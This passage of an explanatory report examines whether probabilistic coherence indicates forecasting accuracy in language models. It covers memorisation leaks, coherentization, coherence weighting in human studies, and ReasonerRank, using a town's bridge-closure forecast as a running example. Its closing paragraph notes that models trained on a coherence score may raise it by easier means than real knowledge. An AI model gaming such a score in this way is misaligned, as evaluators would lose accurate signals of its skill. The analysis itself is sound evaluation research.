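If a model has memorized that a bridge closed, it will give closure a probability near 1 and staying open a probability near 0, which is both coherent and accurate. When some models in a validation have memorized the outcomes and others haven't, coherence and accuracy will correlate because of memorization, and that correlation will be useless for forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that the training data of several of their models extend past the dates of the stock returns they used.

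Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a shift from the honest forecast towards the outcome. If the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happened, the squared error is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, cuts the error to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. Leaks reduce the error most on outcomes that surprised people, because the honest forecast's error is large there.

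The usual test for leaks compares a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie show that this test is not enough on its own, because models also legitimately know more about the period just before their training ended. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after that date, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern that auditors take for a leak.

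They propose two better tests for leakage. Real forecasting skill should change gradually with the date of the question, so a sudden jump in error at the point where the training data end is a sign of leakage. Alternatively, the evaluator can measure how much accuracy changes over the same period for a similar model whose training ended before all the outcomes. If enough questions resolved after every model's training ended, it is simpler to use only those.

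A clean model can still get hints from the questions or from a search engine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Few later articles mention the company, so an evaluator who writes questions from those articles will rarely ask about it. A model that recognizes the questions as old can then infer that the companies it is asked about survived. Searches limited to an earlier date also return pages with wrong dates, or pages that rank highly only because of something that happened later. For the bridges, the town should draw its list from an old register, not from recent news about closures, and give the models saved files instead of a live search.

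### General ability as a shared cause

More capable models tend to be better at both probability and forecasting. Coherence can therefore correlate with accuracy without contributing to it, just as spelling correlates with arithmetic among children of different ages because older children tend to be better at both.

Paleka and colleagues checked for this with MMLU, a general exam benchmark. On questions from forecasting sites, their overall measure of inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.62, and the error rate on MMLU's college-level questions correlated with it at 0.55. On questions written from news articles, the figures were 0.49 and 0.38. The exam results therefore tracked forecasting accuracy nearly as well as the inconsistency measure did.

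To see what coherence adds, the evaluator can compute a partial correlation, which estimates the relation between two quantities among models with the same value of a third:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is inconsistency, $y$ is the Brier score and $z$ is the exam error rate. If inconsistency and exam errors had a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure), the correlation of 0.62 between inconsistency and the Brier score would fall to about 0.39 after controlling for ability.

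A correlation between coherence and accuracy that comes entirely from differences in ability will still help a town choose among models of very different ability if it has no better information. It won't help the town choose between two equally able models, and it gives no reason to think that making a model more coherent will make it more accurate.

### Every incoherent set has a better rival

One link between coherence and accuracy holds for any model and can be shown without data. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) proved that for every incoherent set of forecasts about a list of events, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever happens, and that no alternative improves on a coherent set in this way. The proof covers any continuous proper scoring rule, with the total penalty being the sum of the scores for the individual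 events.

Take the model that gives 0.6 to the bridge closing and 0.6 to its staying open. Its rival gives 0.5 to each:

| | Forecast of closing | Forecast of staying open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closes: 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Bridge closes: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bridge stays open: 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Bridge stays open: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

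The rival wins by 0.02 either way. With squared error the reason is geometric. As in de Finetti's theorem, the coherent sets fill a convex shape with the possible outcomes at its corners. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecasts to the corner that occurs. Moving an incoherent set $f$ to the nearest point $g$ of the shape brings it closer to every corner $v$:

$$\|v-g\|^2\le\|v-f\|^2-\|g-f\|^2$$

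The penalty is therefore guaranteed to fall by at least the squared distance moved, here $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$. For other proper scoring rules, the proof replaces squared distance with a more general measure called a Bregman divergence. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, extends the result to continuous, strictly proper rules that aren't sums over events. The result fails for absolute error, which isn't proper. Under that rule, 0.6 and 0.6 receive a total penalty of 1.0 in both cases, as do 0.5 and 0.5, and no coherent pair receives a lower penalty in both.

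The guarantee covers the total penalty for the set of forecasts, so the repair can still make an individual forecast worse. If the bridge closes, the repair raises the penalty on the forecast of closing from 0.16 to 0.25, and the total falls only because the other forecast improves by more. Yuan and colleagues give a similar example in which a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least one percent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least five percent. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the repair moves the first forecast from the correct value to 0.05 too high.

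The theorem also doesn't rank one forecaster against another. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are coherent, but if the bridge stays open their penalty is about 1.96, far more than the 0.52 for the incoherent pair. The theorem shows that a contradiction reduces accuracy, but in this example it accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.52. Experiments are needed to find out how the rest of the error varies with coherence.

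### Correlations with Brier scores

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy for up to 15 forecasters, built from 2024 models with and without written reasoning. They left out forecasters that did worse than answering 0.5 to every question, since those would have made the correlation look stronger. The table gives the correlations for their logarithmic measure. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

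| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditionals | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The paper's introduction mentions correlations above 0.9, but it reports 40 correlations for single checks (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures), and only the 0.92 is that high. The highest of 40 noisy numbers is probably partly luck. The same check reached 0.71 on the other set of questions, which is still good, and both checks on conditional probabilities did well in every case. The correlation for the negation check, which is the easiest to run and the one most people would think of first, changed sign between the two sets.

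The sample is small too. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.87, and these forecasters aren't independent, because several are the same model asked in two ways. Paleka and colleagues' statistical measure did better overall, at 0.85 and 0.66, but they caution that the trends may not hold for future models. They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

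Andrews and Sarkar's result looks stronger. They ranked 15 newer models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score on next-day stock returns, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216, while arbitrage profit varied almost a hundredfold, so large differences in coherence went with small differences in accuracy.

Some of the agreement also follows from arithmetic alone. A model that answers 0.5 to all 14 events has a Brier score of 0.25. The nearest coherent set, which gives each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25, scores 0.214. Both scores are the same whatever the stock does, so the improvement requires no information about the stock. The least accurate of the 15 models did slightly worse than 0.214. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one answer has to move by about 0.2 to make the set coherent. The inequality above implies that moving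 to the nearest coherent set would lower its Brier score by at least $0.2^2/14\approx0.003$, and by more if several answers have to move. This isn't negligible, because the whole spread among the models is 0.019.

An evaluator can remove the effect by repairing every model's probabilities before computing the Brier scores, then check whether the initially less coherent models are still less accurate. Without that step, and with possible leaks in several models, the 0.91 is good evidence that the two rankings agree on this task but weaker evidence that coherence indicates skill. Andrews and Sarkar also say that their results don't show whether the pattern holds outside stock returns.

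### Forecasters made consistent on purpose

If contradictions caused a large part of a forecaster's error, removing them should reduce that error. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, puts both to GPT-4o mini, and replaces the first answer with the value it would have after the most profitable arbitrage. They repeated the repair up to four times, each time starting from the previous result. The expected-evidence version also added a new related question each time.

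| Check used for the repair | Brier score on news questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.201 to 0.204 |
| Negation and rewording | 0.188 to 0.202 |
| Rewording | 0.174 to 0.176 |
| Expected evidence | 0.171 to 0.173 |

Four rounds of repair with negations cut failures on the negation check from 43 to 9 percent, but the forecasts became less accurate, and failures on the conditional check rose from 88 to 96 percent. The other two single-check versions became somewhat more accurate, but Paleka and colleagues conclude that there was no reliable improvement.

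This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because its guarantee covers a question and its negation together, while the Brier scores here cover only the original questions. If the model answers negations less accurately than plain questions, the repair mixes a worse forecast into a better one. Answers to two wordings of the same question are probably about equally accurate, so combining them works like averaging two attempts.

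Yuan and colleagues' results show even more clearly that more consistent forecasts aren't always more accurate. Moving their news-searching forecaster's probabilities to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8 percent. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the probabilities worsened it by 4.0 percent. Both methods removed every measured contradiction, so they would receive the same coherence score. Averaging ten runs left about half of the contradictions but improved the Brier score by 6.6 percent.

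Their own method did best, cutting the Brier score by 9.3 percent and inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent. It trains a small model on past outcomes to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7 percent. Most of the extra accuracy seems to come from the evidence in the reasoning, and a contradiction is useful as a sign that the evidence should be rechecked.

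Training for accuracy may improve consistency more dependably than training for consistency improves accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training a small model on forecasting outcomes reduced its arbitrage violations by 15 percent overall, although the training did not target consistency.

### Good results with wrong explanations

A validation can also test whether coherent explanations tend to be correct. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports experiments on two tasks, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5. In the first, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that translates code into a form the machine can run. In the second, it tuned the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes to the settings. In each round, the model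 saw some measurements, explained what was holding performance back, and picked a change.

| Task | Change improved the result | Measurements moved as the explanation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a network | 60% | 90% |

On one program, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses. The program got about 1 percent faster, but the cache miss rate hardly changed. In the tuning task, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training, but its fix made the network's error measure 52 percent worse.

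Chacón Sartori attributes the difference to what the model can observe. Hardware counters give only indirect signs of what a processor is doing, so the model falls back on familiar rules of thumb, which often work for reasons other than the ones it gives. A network's training measurements show the problem directly, but they don't determine which remedy is right.

Two tasks are enough to refute the claim that a coherent explanation always identifies the right cause. But they can't show that observability causes the reversal, because the tasks also differ in the number of options, the amount of established advice in the training data and the difficulty of choosing well. Chacón Sartori accepts this and claims only that the pattern can occur, not that it is common. A better test would use a single task and hide some of its measurements.

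The experiments don't support the paper's claim that greater coherence accompanies less correct explanation where observability is low. Chacón Sartori assumed coherence was constant instead of measuring it, because the required output format forced the model to link observation, explanation and action. The study therefore can't show a correlation between coherence and correctness. The success rates may also depend heavily on the set-up. In a side experiment that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, average success on the programs was never above 33 percent. The experiments do support checking a model's stated cause against a measurement whenever one exists, even if its advice has worked.

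### From known bridges to the unknown one

If the test on 300 bridges shows that more coherent models had lower Brier scores, the town has a reason to prefer the more coherent of two similar models for its ten-year forecast. It still doesn't know how accurate that forecast is, because a Brier score of 0.15 on one-year closures doesn't estimate the score at ten years. The comparison across models also doesn't support any particular answer. For that, the town needs evidence that the model it has chosen is more accurate when its answers are more coherent.

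Applying the one-year results to ten-year forecasts assumes that the relation between scores and accuracy still holds. Paleka and colleagues hypothesize that their correlations extend to longer horizons and more capable forecasters. The town can test part of this by running the validation at one month, six months and a year. If the relation weakens steadily as the horizon grows, the town shouldn't rely on it at ten years. If it stays the same, the town has somewhat more reason to rely on it, although ten years is still far outside the tested range. A new model also needs its own test if it is much more capable than the ones in the validation, or if its developer made it coherent by a different method.

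For some judgments, there are no similar questions with known answers. If a model advises a household on a tax to clean up rivers, an evaluator has no correct prices for cleaner water to check the advice against. The evaluator could check the model's forecasts of how the clean-up would affect the rivers, but that wouldn't show that the model weighs those effects against the tax as the household would.

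If the validation finds no relation between coherence and accuracy, the town should stop using coherence to judge accuracy on questions like these. It should still object to contradictory probabilities, such as 0.6 for each of two outcomes that can't both happen, because it can't plan a budget around both numbers.

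## Combining the scores or keeping them apart

Once the town has scored several models on evidence, formal rules and internal coherence, it still has to choose one. Suppose three models have these scores, all on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Model | Evidence | Formal | Internal | Plain average | Average, evidence counted twice | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
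| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

C ranks first under the plain average, A ranks first when evidence is counted twice, and B ranks first when models are ranked by their worst score. A model that did at least as well as the others on every criterion would not rank behind them under any of these rules. Here each model has a weakness, so the result depends on how far a strength can make up for a weakness.

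### What each rule allows a model to trade

In a plain average, 0.1 on one criterion is worth 0.1 on any other. C scores 0.30 less than B on evidence but 0.25 more on each of the other two criteria, so its average is higher. If the evidence score is the share of claims that the file supports, the town would choose a model whose claims mostly lack support.

If evidence counts twice, a model must gain 0.2 elsewhere to make up for losing 0.1 on evidence. In this example, if the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, C wins when evidence has less than about 41 percent of the total weight, A wins above that, and B never wins. An evaluator who can't explain why evidence deserves 50 percent rather than 40 should report both winners.

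The worst-score rule doesn't let a high score make up for a low one. It suits cases where any one failure makes the answer useless, such as a letter refusing a benefit, which needs true facts, the right rule and reasons that match the decision. But it ignores everything except the worst score, so it would rank B above a model with scores of 0.69, 1 and 1.

The town could also require a minimum evidence score before considering the other two criteria. A minimum of 0.6 removes C, and B then beats A on those criteria by 0.70 to 0.60. A minimum of 0.8 leaves only A. Scores just above and below the minimum may differ only by luck, so the town should set it at the lowest score it could accept and collect more answers from any model close to it.

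Reporting the three scores separately avoids all these assumptions but leaves readers to choose a model according to their needs. A clerk who checks every claim against the file anyway might reasonably choose C, but someone who will act on the claims without checking them should not.

For most judgments that nobody can check, it is probably best to publish all three scores and require a minimum evidence score when choosing a model. A model with no information about the bridge can still get high formal and internal scores, but a high evidence score is harder to get. The town should write down its rule for choosing before it sees the scores, because with three rules and three models it could otherwise justify any choice.

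### Putting the scores on one scale

The example assumed that all the scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher being better, but real scores don't all work that way. Arbitrage profit is usually small and falls as a model improves, while support is a share that rises.

One solution is to fix two anchors for each criterion. For arbitrage profit on the 14 stock events, a perfect profit of 0 could score 1, and a profit of 0.25, the result of answering 0.5 to everything, could score 0. GPT-OSS-120B, with a profit of 0.0021, would then score 0.99, and Mistral Small 3.2, with 0.1994, would score 0.20. The lower anchor depends on what one judges to be useless. A profit of 0.01 scores 0.96 on this scale, but it would score 0.80 if the town decided that a profit of 0.05 already makes a set of forecasts useless. The worst-score rule is especially sensitive to this choice because it compares scores directly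 across criteria.

Ranks need no anchors, but they make a model's result depend on which other models are compared. If the town adds up each model's ranks on the three criteria, A and B tie. If a fourth model is then added, with scores of 0.8 on evidence and 0.3 on the other two criteria, it ranks between A and B on evidence and last on the others. A then moves ahead of B, although neither model's scores have changed.

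An average can also give a criterion much more influence than its weight suggests. If all the models score between 0.88 and 0.91 on evidence and between 0.2 and 0.9 on internal coherence, coherence will decide the ranking even if evidence has twice the weight. Stretching the evidence scores to fill the scale would fix that, but it would also turn a difference of 0.03, which may be noise, into the largest possible one.

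It would be better to express incoherence in units of error, so that the town would know what it was trading. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, shows how far this is possible without outcomes. The method finds the smallest calibration error that a model's answers to related questions could have under any possible outcomes. Calibration error here means the gap between each answer and how often the event happens when the model gives that answer. In one example, a model's probabilities for an event and its negation are, equally often, 0 and ½, 1 and ½, 0 and ¾, or 1 and ¼. The answers are on average 3/16 away from the nearest coherent pair, but they guarantee a calibration error of only 1/16. Treating the distance as calibration error would overstate this minimum by a factor of three.

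Kato tested four predictors on two sets of classification questions and found a positive minimum error, between 0.029 and 0.194, in all seven combinations that reached the main test. The true errors may be much larger. A minimum of zero means only that the answers don't prove the model badly calibrated.

### Coherentization

An evaluator can also use coherence to improve the probabilities themselves. Coherentization replaces an incoherent set with the nearest coherent one. If $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the stated probabilities and $\mathcal C$ contains all the coherent sets, the repaired probabilities $\hat p$ and the distance $d$ that they moved are

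$$\hat p=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2,\qquad d=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\hat p_i)^2}$$

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example with four possibilities, exactly one of which is true. An analyst assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives the nearest set that adds up to 1, which is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, at a distance of 0.10 from the original. By the theorem of Predd and colleagues, this correction lowers the total Brier penalty whichever possibility is true.

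Dividing each number by 1.2 would also work, and gives about 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25. The two methods differ more when some probabilities are small. Suppose a model gives 0.02, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 to four possible causes of a bridge closure. The nearest coherent set is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the repair rules out the first cause. Division keeps it at about 0.013. A town that needs to prepare for unlikely causes should prefer division, or check for zeros after the repair.

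Mandel and his co-authors tested coherentization on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a captured man from a fictional region with four tribes. They knew the size of each tribe, how common 12 characteristics (such as speaking a certain language) were in it, and which of these characteristics the man had. Each analyst then gave the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. Half used a structured technique that their organisation taught, but it didn't help. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.77 with the technique and 1.54 without it.

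The correct answers, calculated with Bayes' theorem on the assumption that the characteristics were independent within each tribe, were 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31. The analysts' average absolute error fell 35 percent, from 0.23 to 0.15, after coherentization. Averaging all 50 coherentized sets reduced it to 0.09, 61 percent below the original error. Dividing by the total did slightly better than taking the nearest coherent set, with an error of 0.13 before any averaging.

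These gains are weaker evidence of the analysts' knowledge than they seem. When the researchers replaced an analyst's answers with four random numbers between 0 and 1, coherentization cut the error by about the same proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. Someone who knew nothing about the man and gave each tribe 0.25 would have had an error of 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's after coherentization. The error of 0.09 for the average of 50 analysts is a third lower than that. Averaging did bring out some real knowledge, because the analysts' ranking of the tribes became steadily more accurate as the group grew, while averaging random numbers had no such effect.

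Tests of coherentization on language models should therefore include the same two comparisons, with random answers and with equal probabilities. Otherwise, an evaluator could easily mistake the arithmetic benefit of making four numbers add up to 1 for skill.

### Coherence weighting

Coherence weighting takes the idea a step further. If several judges answer the same related questions, the evaluator repairs each judge's answers and then averages them, giving more weight to the judges whose answers needed less repair. A common formula for the weight of judge $j$, which Wang and others proposed in 2011, is

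$$w_j=e^{-\beta d_j},\qquad \bar p_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\hat p_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance that judge $j$'s answers had to move, $\hat p_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s repaired probability for event $i$, and $\bar p_i$ is the combined forecast. $\beta$ controls how strongly the formula penalizes contradictions. At $\beta=0$ all the judges count equally, and at very high values only the most coherent one counts.

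Suppose three judges estimate the chance that a bridge first closes in years one to five, that it first closes in years six to ten, and that it closes at some point in the ten years. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. With $\beta=10$:

| Judge | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | All ten years | All ten years, repaired | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
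| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.069 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.173 | 0.18 |

The plain average of the repaired ten-year forecasts is 0.47. The weighted average is (0.30 + 0.50 × 0.42 + 0.18 × 0.70) / 1.68, or about 0.38. With $\beta=100$ it would be 0.30, which is simply the first judge's answer. (The combined set needs no second repair, because an average of coherent sets is itself coherent.)

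The method is attractive because it needs neither outcomes nor a record of past forecasts. Unlike peer prediction, it can work out a judge's weight without a second judge. Its usefulness depends on whether the judges who contradict themselves least also know most.

### Four studies of people

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked 58 psychology students about 60 topics. On each topic the students gave four probabilities, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Repairing incoherent probabilities and giving more weight to the more coherent students together improved on a plain average by up to 30 percent. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, slightly overstate this result when they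 sum up this and three earlier studies as showing gains of more than 30 percent.

Mandel and his co-authors found no such gain. With $\beta=5$, the weighted average of their analysts was slightly less accurate than the plain average of the repaired answers, and other values of $\beta$ led to the same conclusion. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found mixed results for weighting. Coherentization always improved accuracy in their experiment, but the benefit of weighting depended on how they asked for the probabilities and which weights they used. Weighting also helped more on the questions they had used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones.

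Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough comparison, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. They reanalysed the answers of the same 58 students, along with those of 2,858 people from four experiments about a fictional island with two species of turtle. The turtle participants were given some of the probabilities and had to work out the rest, which could be calculated exactly with Bayes' theorem. The researchers drew random groups of up to 100 people, repaired everyone's answers first, and compared weighted with plain averages, so the differences come from weighting alone. At best, weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4 percent on the general-knowledge questions and by 38.0 percent on the turtle questions.

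The first of these figures probably makes the method look better than it is, because it is based on absolute error. A Brier score would have been a harder test. When the correct answer is 0 or 1, the absolute error of a plain average equals the average of the individual errors, so the plain average gains nothing from combining people's estimates. Absolute error also rewards exaggeration, and the most severe weights often selected people who were both coherent and certain.

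Collins and colleagues explain the gains by two routes. In the *causal* route, following the rules of probability makes the answer accurate. In the turtle task, for example, anyone who applies Bayes' theorem correctly to the given numbers gets the right answer. In the *diagnostic* route, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will assign a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "one of the two". These answers are coherent because they are correct, even if the person has never heard of the rule that links them.

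Some of the students answered the related questions one after another, while the others answered questions on all the other topics in between. Weighting helped more in the second group, even though staying coherent was harder there. The diagnostic route explains this result. People who know the rule but not the facts can make their numbers fit when related questions come together. If the questions are far apart, people who don't know the facts tend to contradict themselves, so coherence better distinguishes them from people who do.

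The causal route may also explain why weighting failed with the intelligence analysts. Mandel and his co-authors suggest instead that, because the task supplied all the relevant information, the repair may already have captured most of the benefit. But the turtle task also supplied all the relevant information, and weighting still helped there after the repair. Coherence requires more in the turtle task, where an answer that is coherent with the given numbers is correct. An analyst could make four probabilities add up to 1 without using any of the 12 characteristics properly.

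### When weighting makes the average worse

Weighting people by coherence fails when they are coherent but inaccurate. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 0.5 to every question. Their answers happened to be coherent, so they received high weights, although their average error was about 0.25. In one version of the task, with $\beta=100$, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25 because a larger group was more likely to include one of these participants.

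Karvetski and colleagues met the same problem, which they call the "fifty-fifty blip". People often say 0.5 when they have no idea, and such answers always pass a negation check. Their weights worked better without the negation. The three questions about the bridge expose this habit, because two of the answers should add up to the third, and 0.5 and 0.5 don't add up to 0.5. At $\beta=10$, a judge who answered 0.5 to all three would have a weight of about 0.06.

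People who are certain of something false are harder to detect. Someone who firmly believes that Aldrin was first will give 0, 1 and 1, and no check on those three numbers can tell this person from an expert. Collins and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ lowered the average error on the general-knowledge questions but made weighting beat the plain average slightly less often. Occasionally the weight was concentrated on someone who was coherent, certain and wrong, which made the error large. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula above to two alternatives because it allows milder weights.

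Coherence on other topics was a much weaker guide. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student by coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small, and almost none were reliable when related questions appeared together. This weighting worked on the turtle questions, where one rule solves every question. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) nevertheless try to pick good forecasters with a separate questionnaire on how well people understand and apply probability, in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. For a town with a single question about a bridge, it seems safer to base the weights on questions about that bridge.

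### How much of this applies to language models

Several researchers have tried coherentization on language models, but few have tested coherence weighting on them. All the large gains described above come from human judgments, so a town shouldn't assume it will see similar gains when it combines models.

Coherentization has produced small gains so far, such as a slight improvement in the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' forecaster. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) studied systems that send related questions to different models. In one case, four models were each given a different sector and estimated the chance that the largest stock-market launch by an American AI startup in 2026 would come from it. The sectors covered every possibility, but the four probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1. Across 1,876 groups of related questions and four models, between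 33 and 94 percent of the combined answers were incoherent, depending on how the questions were related.

Repairing these answers clearly improved the Brier score for negations, for "A and B", and for sets of alternatives. For "A or B" the gain was only 0.0027 and could have been due to chance. Kotawala suspects that some of those questions resolved in ways that broke the assumed relation, in which case the repair can make forecasts worse. Kotawala also tried to have the models fix the contradictions themselves by letting them look things up, telling them about the full set of alternatives, and having another model combine the answers, but each of these either failed or made matters worse.

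*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) corrects the model itself rather than its answers. It proves that moving a model to the nearest coherent one brings it closer to an ideal coherent model. That ideal could be coherent but wrong, so moving closer to it may not make the model's judgments more accurate.

There are reasons to expect both routes in language models. Long-range forecasts require knowing the facts and being able to combine them, and separate sessions resemble the condition in which the students answered related questions far apart. But models also share many misconceptions, so several models on a panel may confidently give the same wrong answer, and weighting would favour all of them. The weights would also depend on how the questions are worded. Andrews and Sarkar note that they haven't shown their ranking of models by coherence would stay the same if they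 asked the questions differently.

If the town has past questions with known outcomes, it doesn't need coherence weights. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) gives each language model in a group its own weight, chosen to minimise the Brier score of the combined forecast on past questions, and then tests those weights on new questions. When there are no suitable past questions, the plain average of repaired forecasts is a sensible default. Anyone who still wants coherence weights should keep $\beta$ at 10 or below, include a set of alternatives that exposes judges who always answer 0.5, and report the plain average as well.

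### ReasonerRank

*ReasonerRank* is an attempt to combine different criteria into one ranking of language models without using any correct answers. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonerRank*, ask each model for an answer, three steps of reasoning, supporting evidence and a conclusion. They then calculate three scores:

- **Instruction following:** the model loses one point for each part that is missing.
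- **Reasoning consistency:** the average similarity in meaning between each step and the next.
- **Evidence:** the average similarity between each step and the closest piece of evidence that the model itself supplied.

Adding the scores without weights gives a first ranking. The top-ranked models, six in most of the experiments, then vote on every question. The final ranking orders all the models by how often their answers match the winning one.

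The researchers compared the results with rankings by actual accuracy. Their main measure calculates the share of models that the two rankings have in common in the top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages those shares. The table shows the results for 14 models on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, alongside the average values for a random order.

| Method | Overlap with the accuracy ranking | Share of the true top three found |
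|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| The three scores alone | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Majority vote of all the models | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Full method | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The full method looks good, but the three scores do no better than a random order. Almost all the success comes from the vote. Even there the advantage over a simple majority is fragile. With 11 or 12 models the majority vote did better, and with 16 models the full method beat it on overlap for only four of the 15 possible sizes of the voting group. An evaluator without correct answers can't tell which size to use. (On a set of school mathematics problems with ten models the advantage was much larger, 0.83 against 0.51.)

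The weak scores are unsurprising. Two steps can be similar because one repeats the other, and a step can resemble evidence that contradicts it. The evidence also comes from the model being tested, so the score doesn't measure whether the evidence is true. Adding the scores without weights brings back the problem of scale, because a missing part lowers the total by a whole point, while similarities usually differ by much less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study models that reason well but ignore the requested format.

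The result shows that combining three plausible scores does not necessarily produce a good one. Anyone who designs a combined score can test it the same way, by using questions with known answers and comparing the score with a random order and with each of its parts.

### What a conflict between the scores points to

When a model scores well on some measures and poorly on others, the pattern often suggests where to look for the fault. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern and a check that would confirm it.

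| Pattern | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence high, formal low | The model uses the file well but doesn't connect its answers | Ask the related questions in one prompt |
| Evidence low, formal and internal high | The model repeats a claim that the file doesn't support, or the file is incomplete | Count contradicted and silent claims separately |
| Internal high, formal low | A systematic error that repetition doesn't reveal | See whether the errors all go in one direction |
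| Evidence and formal high, internal low | Unstable answers, or wordings that don't mean the same thing | Repeat the identical question and reread the wordings |
| All three low | The question may be unclear | Have two people answer it and compare how they understood it |

Model A has the first pattern. Andrews and Sarkar interpret their joint-prompt results as a sign that models may be able to forecast more coherently when they are made to reason across events. If A's contradictions disappear in a joint prompt, the town can keep the model and change the way it asks. If they remain, A probably misapplies the rule, and coherentization will hide the problem without solving it. When the task is to apply a regulation, the same pattern more often means the answer left out a condition.

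Model C has the second pattern and is the most dangerous of the three for a town that doesn't check claims, because it gives the same answers when asked again and gives reasons that fit them. If the file doesn't address most of its unsupported claims, the town should look for further records before it blames the model. If the file contradicts them, the high internal score only shows that the model makes the same mistake every time.

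Averaging repeated answers, one of the two usual remedies, helps little with the third pattern because the answers hardly vary. The other remedy, correcting the answers, can help if the errors tend to go in one direction. Jev, for example, tends to overestimate every label, so its estimates all need to be lower.

None of these patterns shows which of several contradictory answers is wrong. Kato proves that the error in a set of related answers can't be assigned to one particular question without assumptions about the others, and gives an example in which every pair of answers is incoherent although both kinds of answer are perfectly calibrated. In the example, the model gives an event a probability of 1 when it will happen and 0 when it won't. It always gives the negation a probability of 0.5, and the negation is true half the time. When the event happens, coherentization changes 1 and 0.5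 to 0.75 and 0.25, which makes the first answer less accurate. A town that only needs to know whether its bridge will close would therefore have done better to use the original answer.

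## What happens when models are trained on the scores

More coherent models tend to forecast better, which gives developers a reason to reward coherence during training, but the correlation may not hold once they do. It came from models that nobody had trained on the score, where coherence was probably a by-product of other things, such as knowing the facts or handling probabilities well. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and there are usually easier ways to raise it than learning more about the world.

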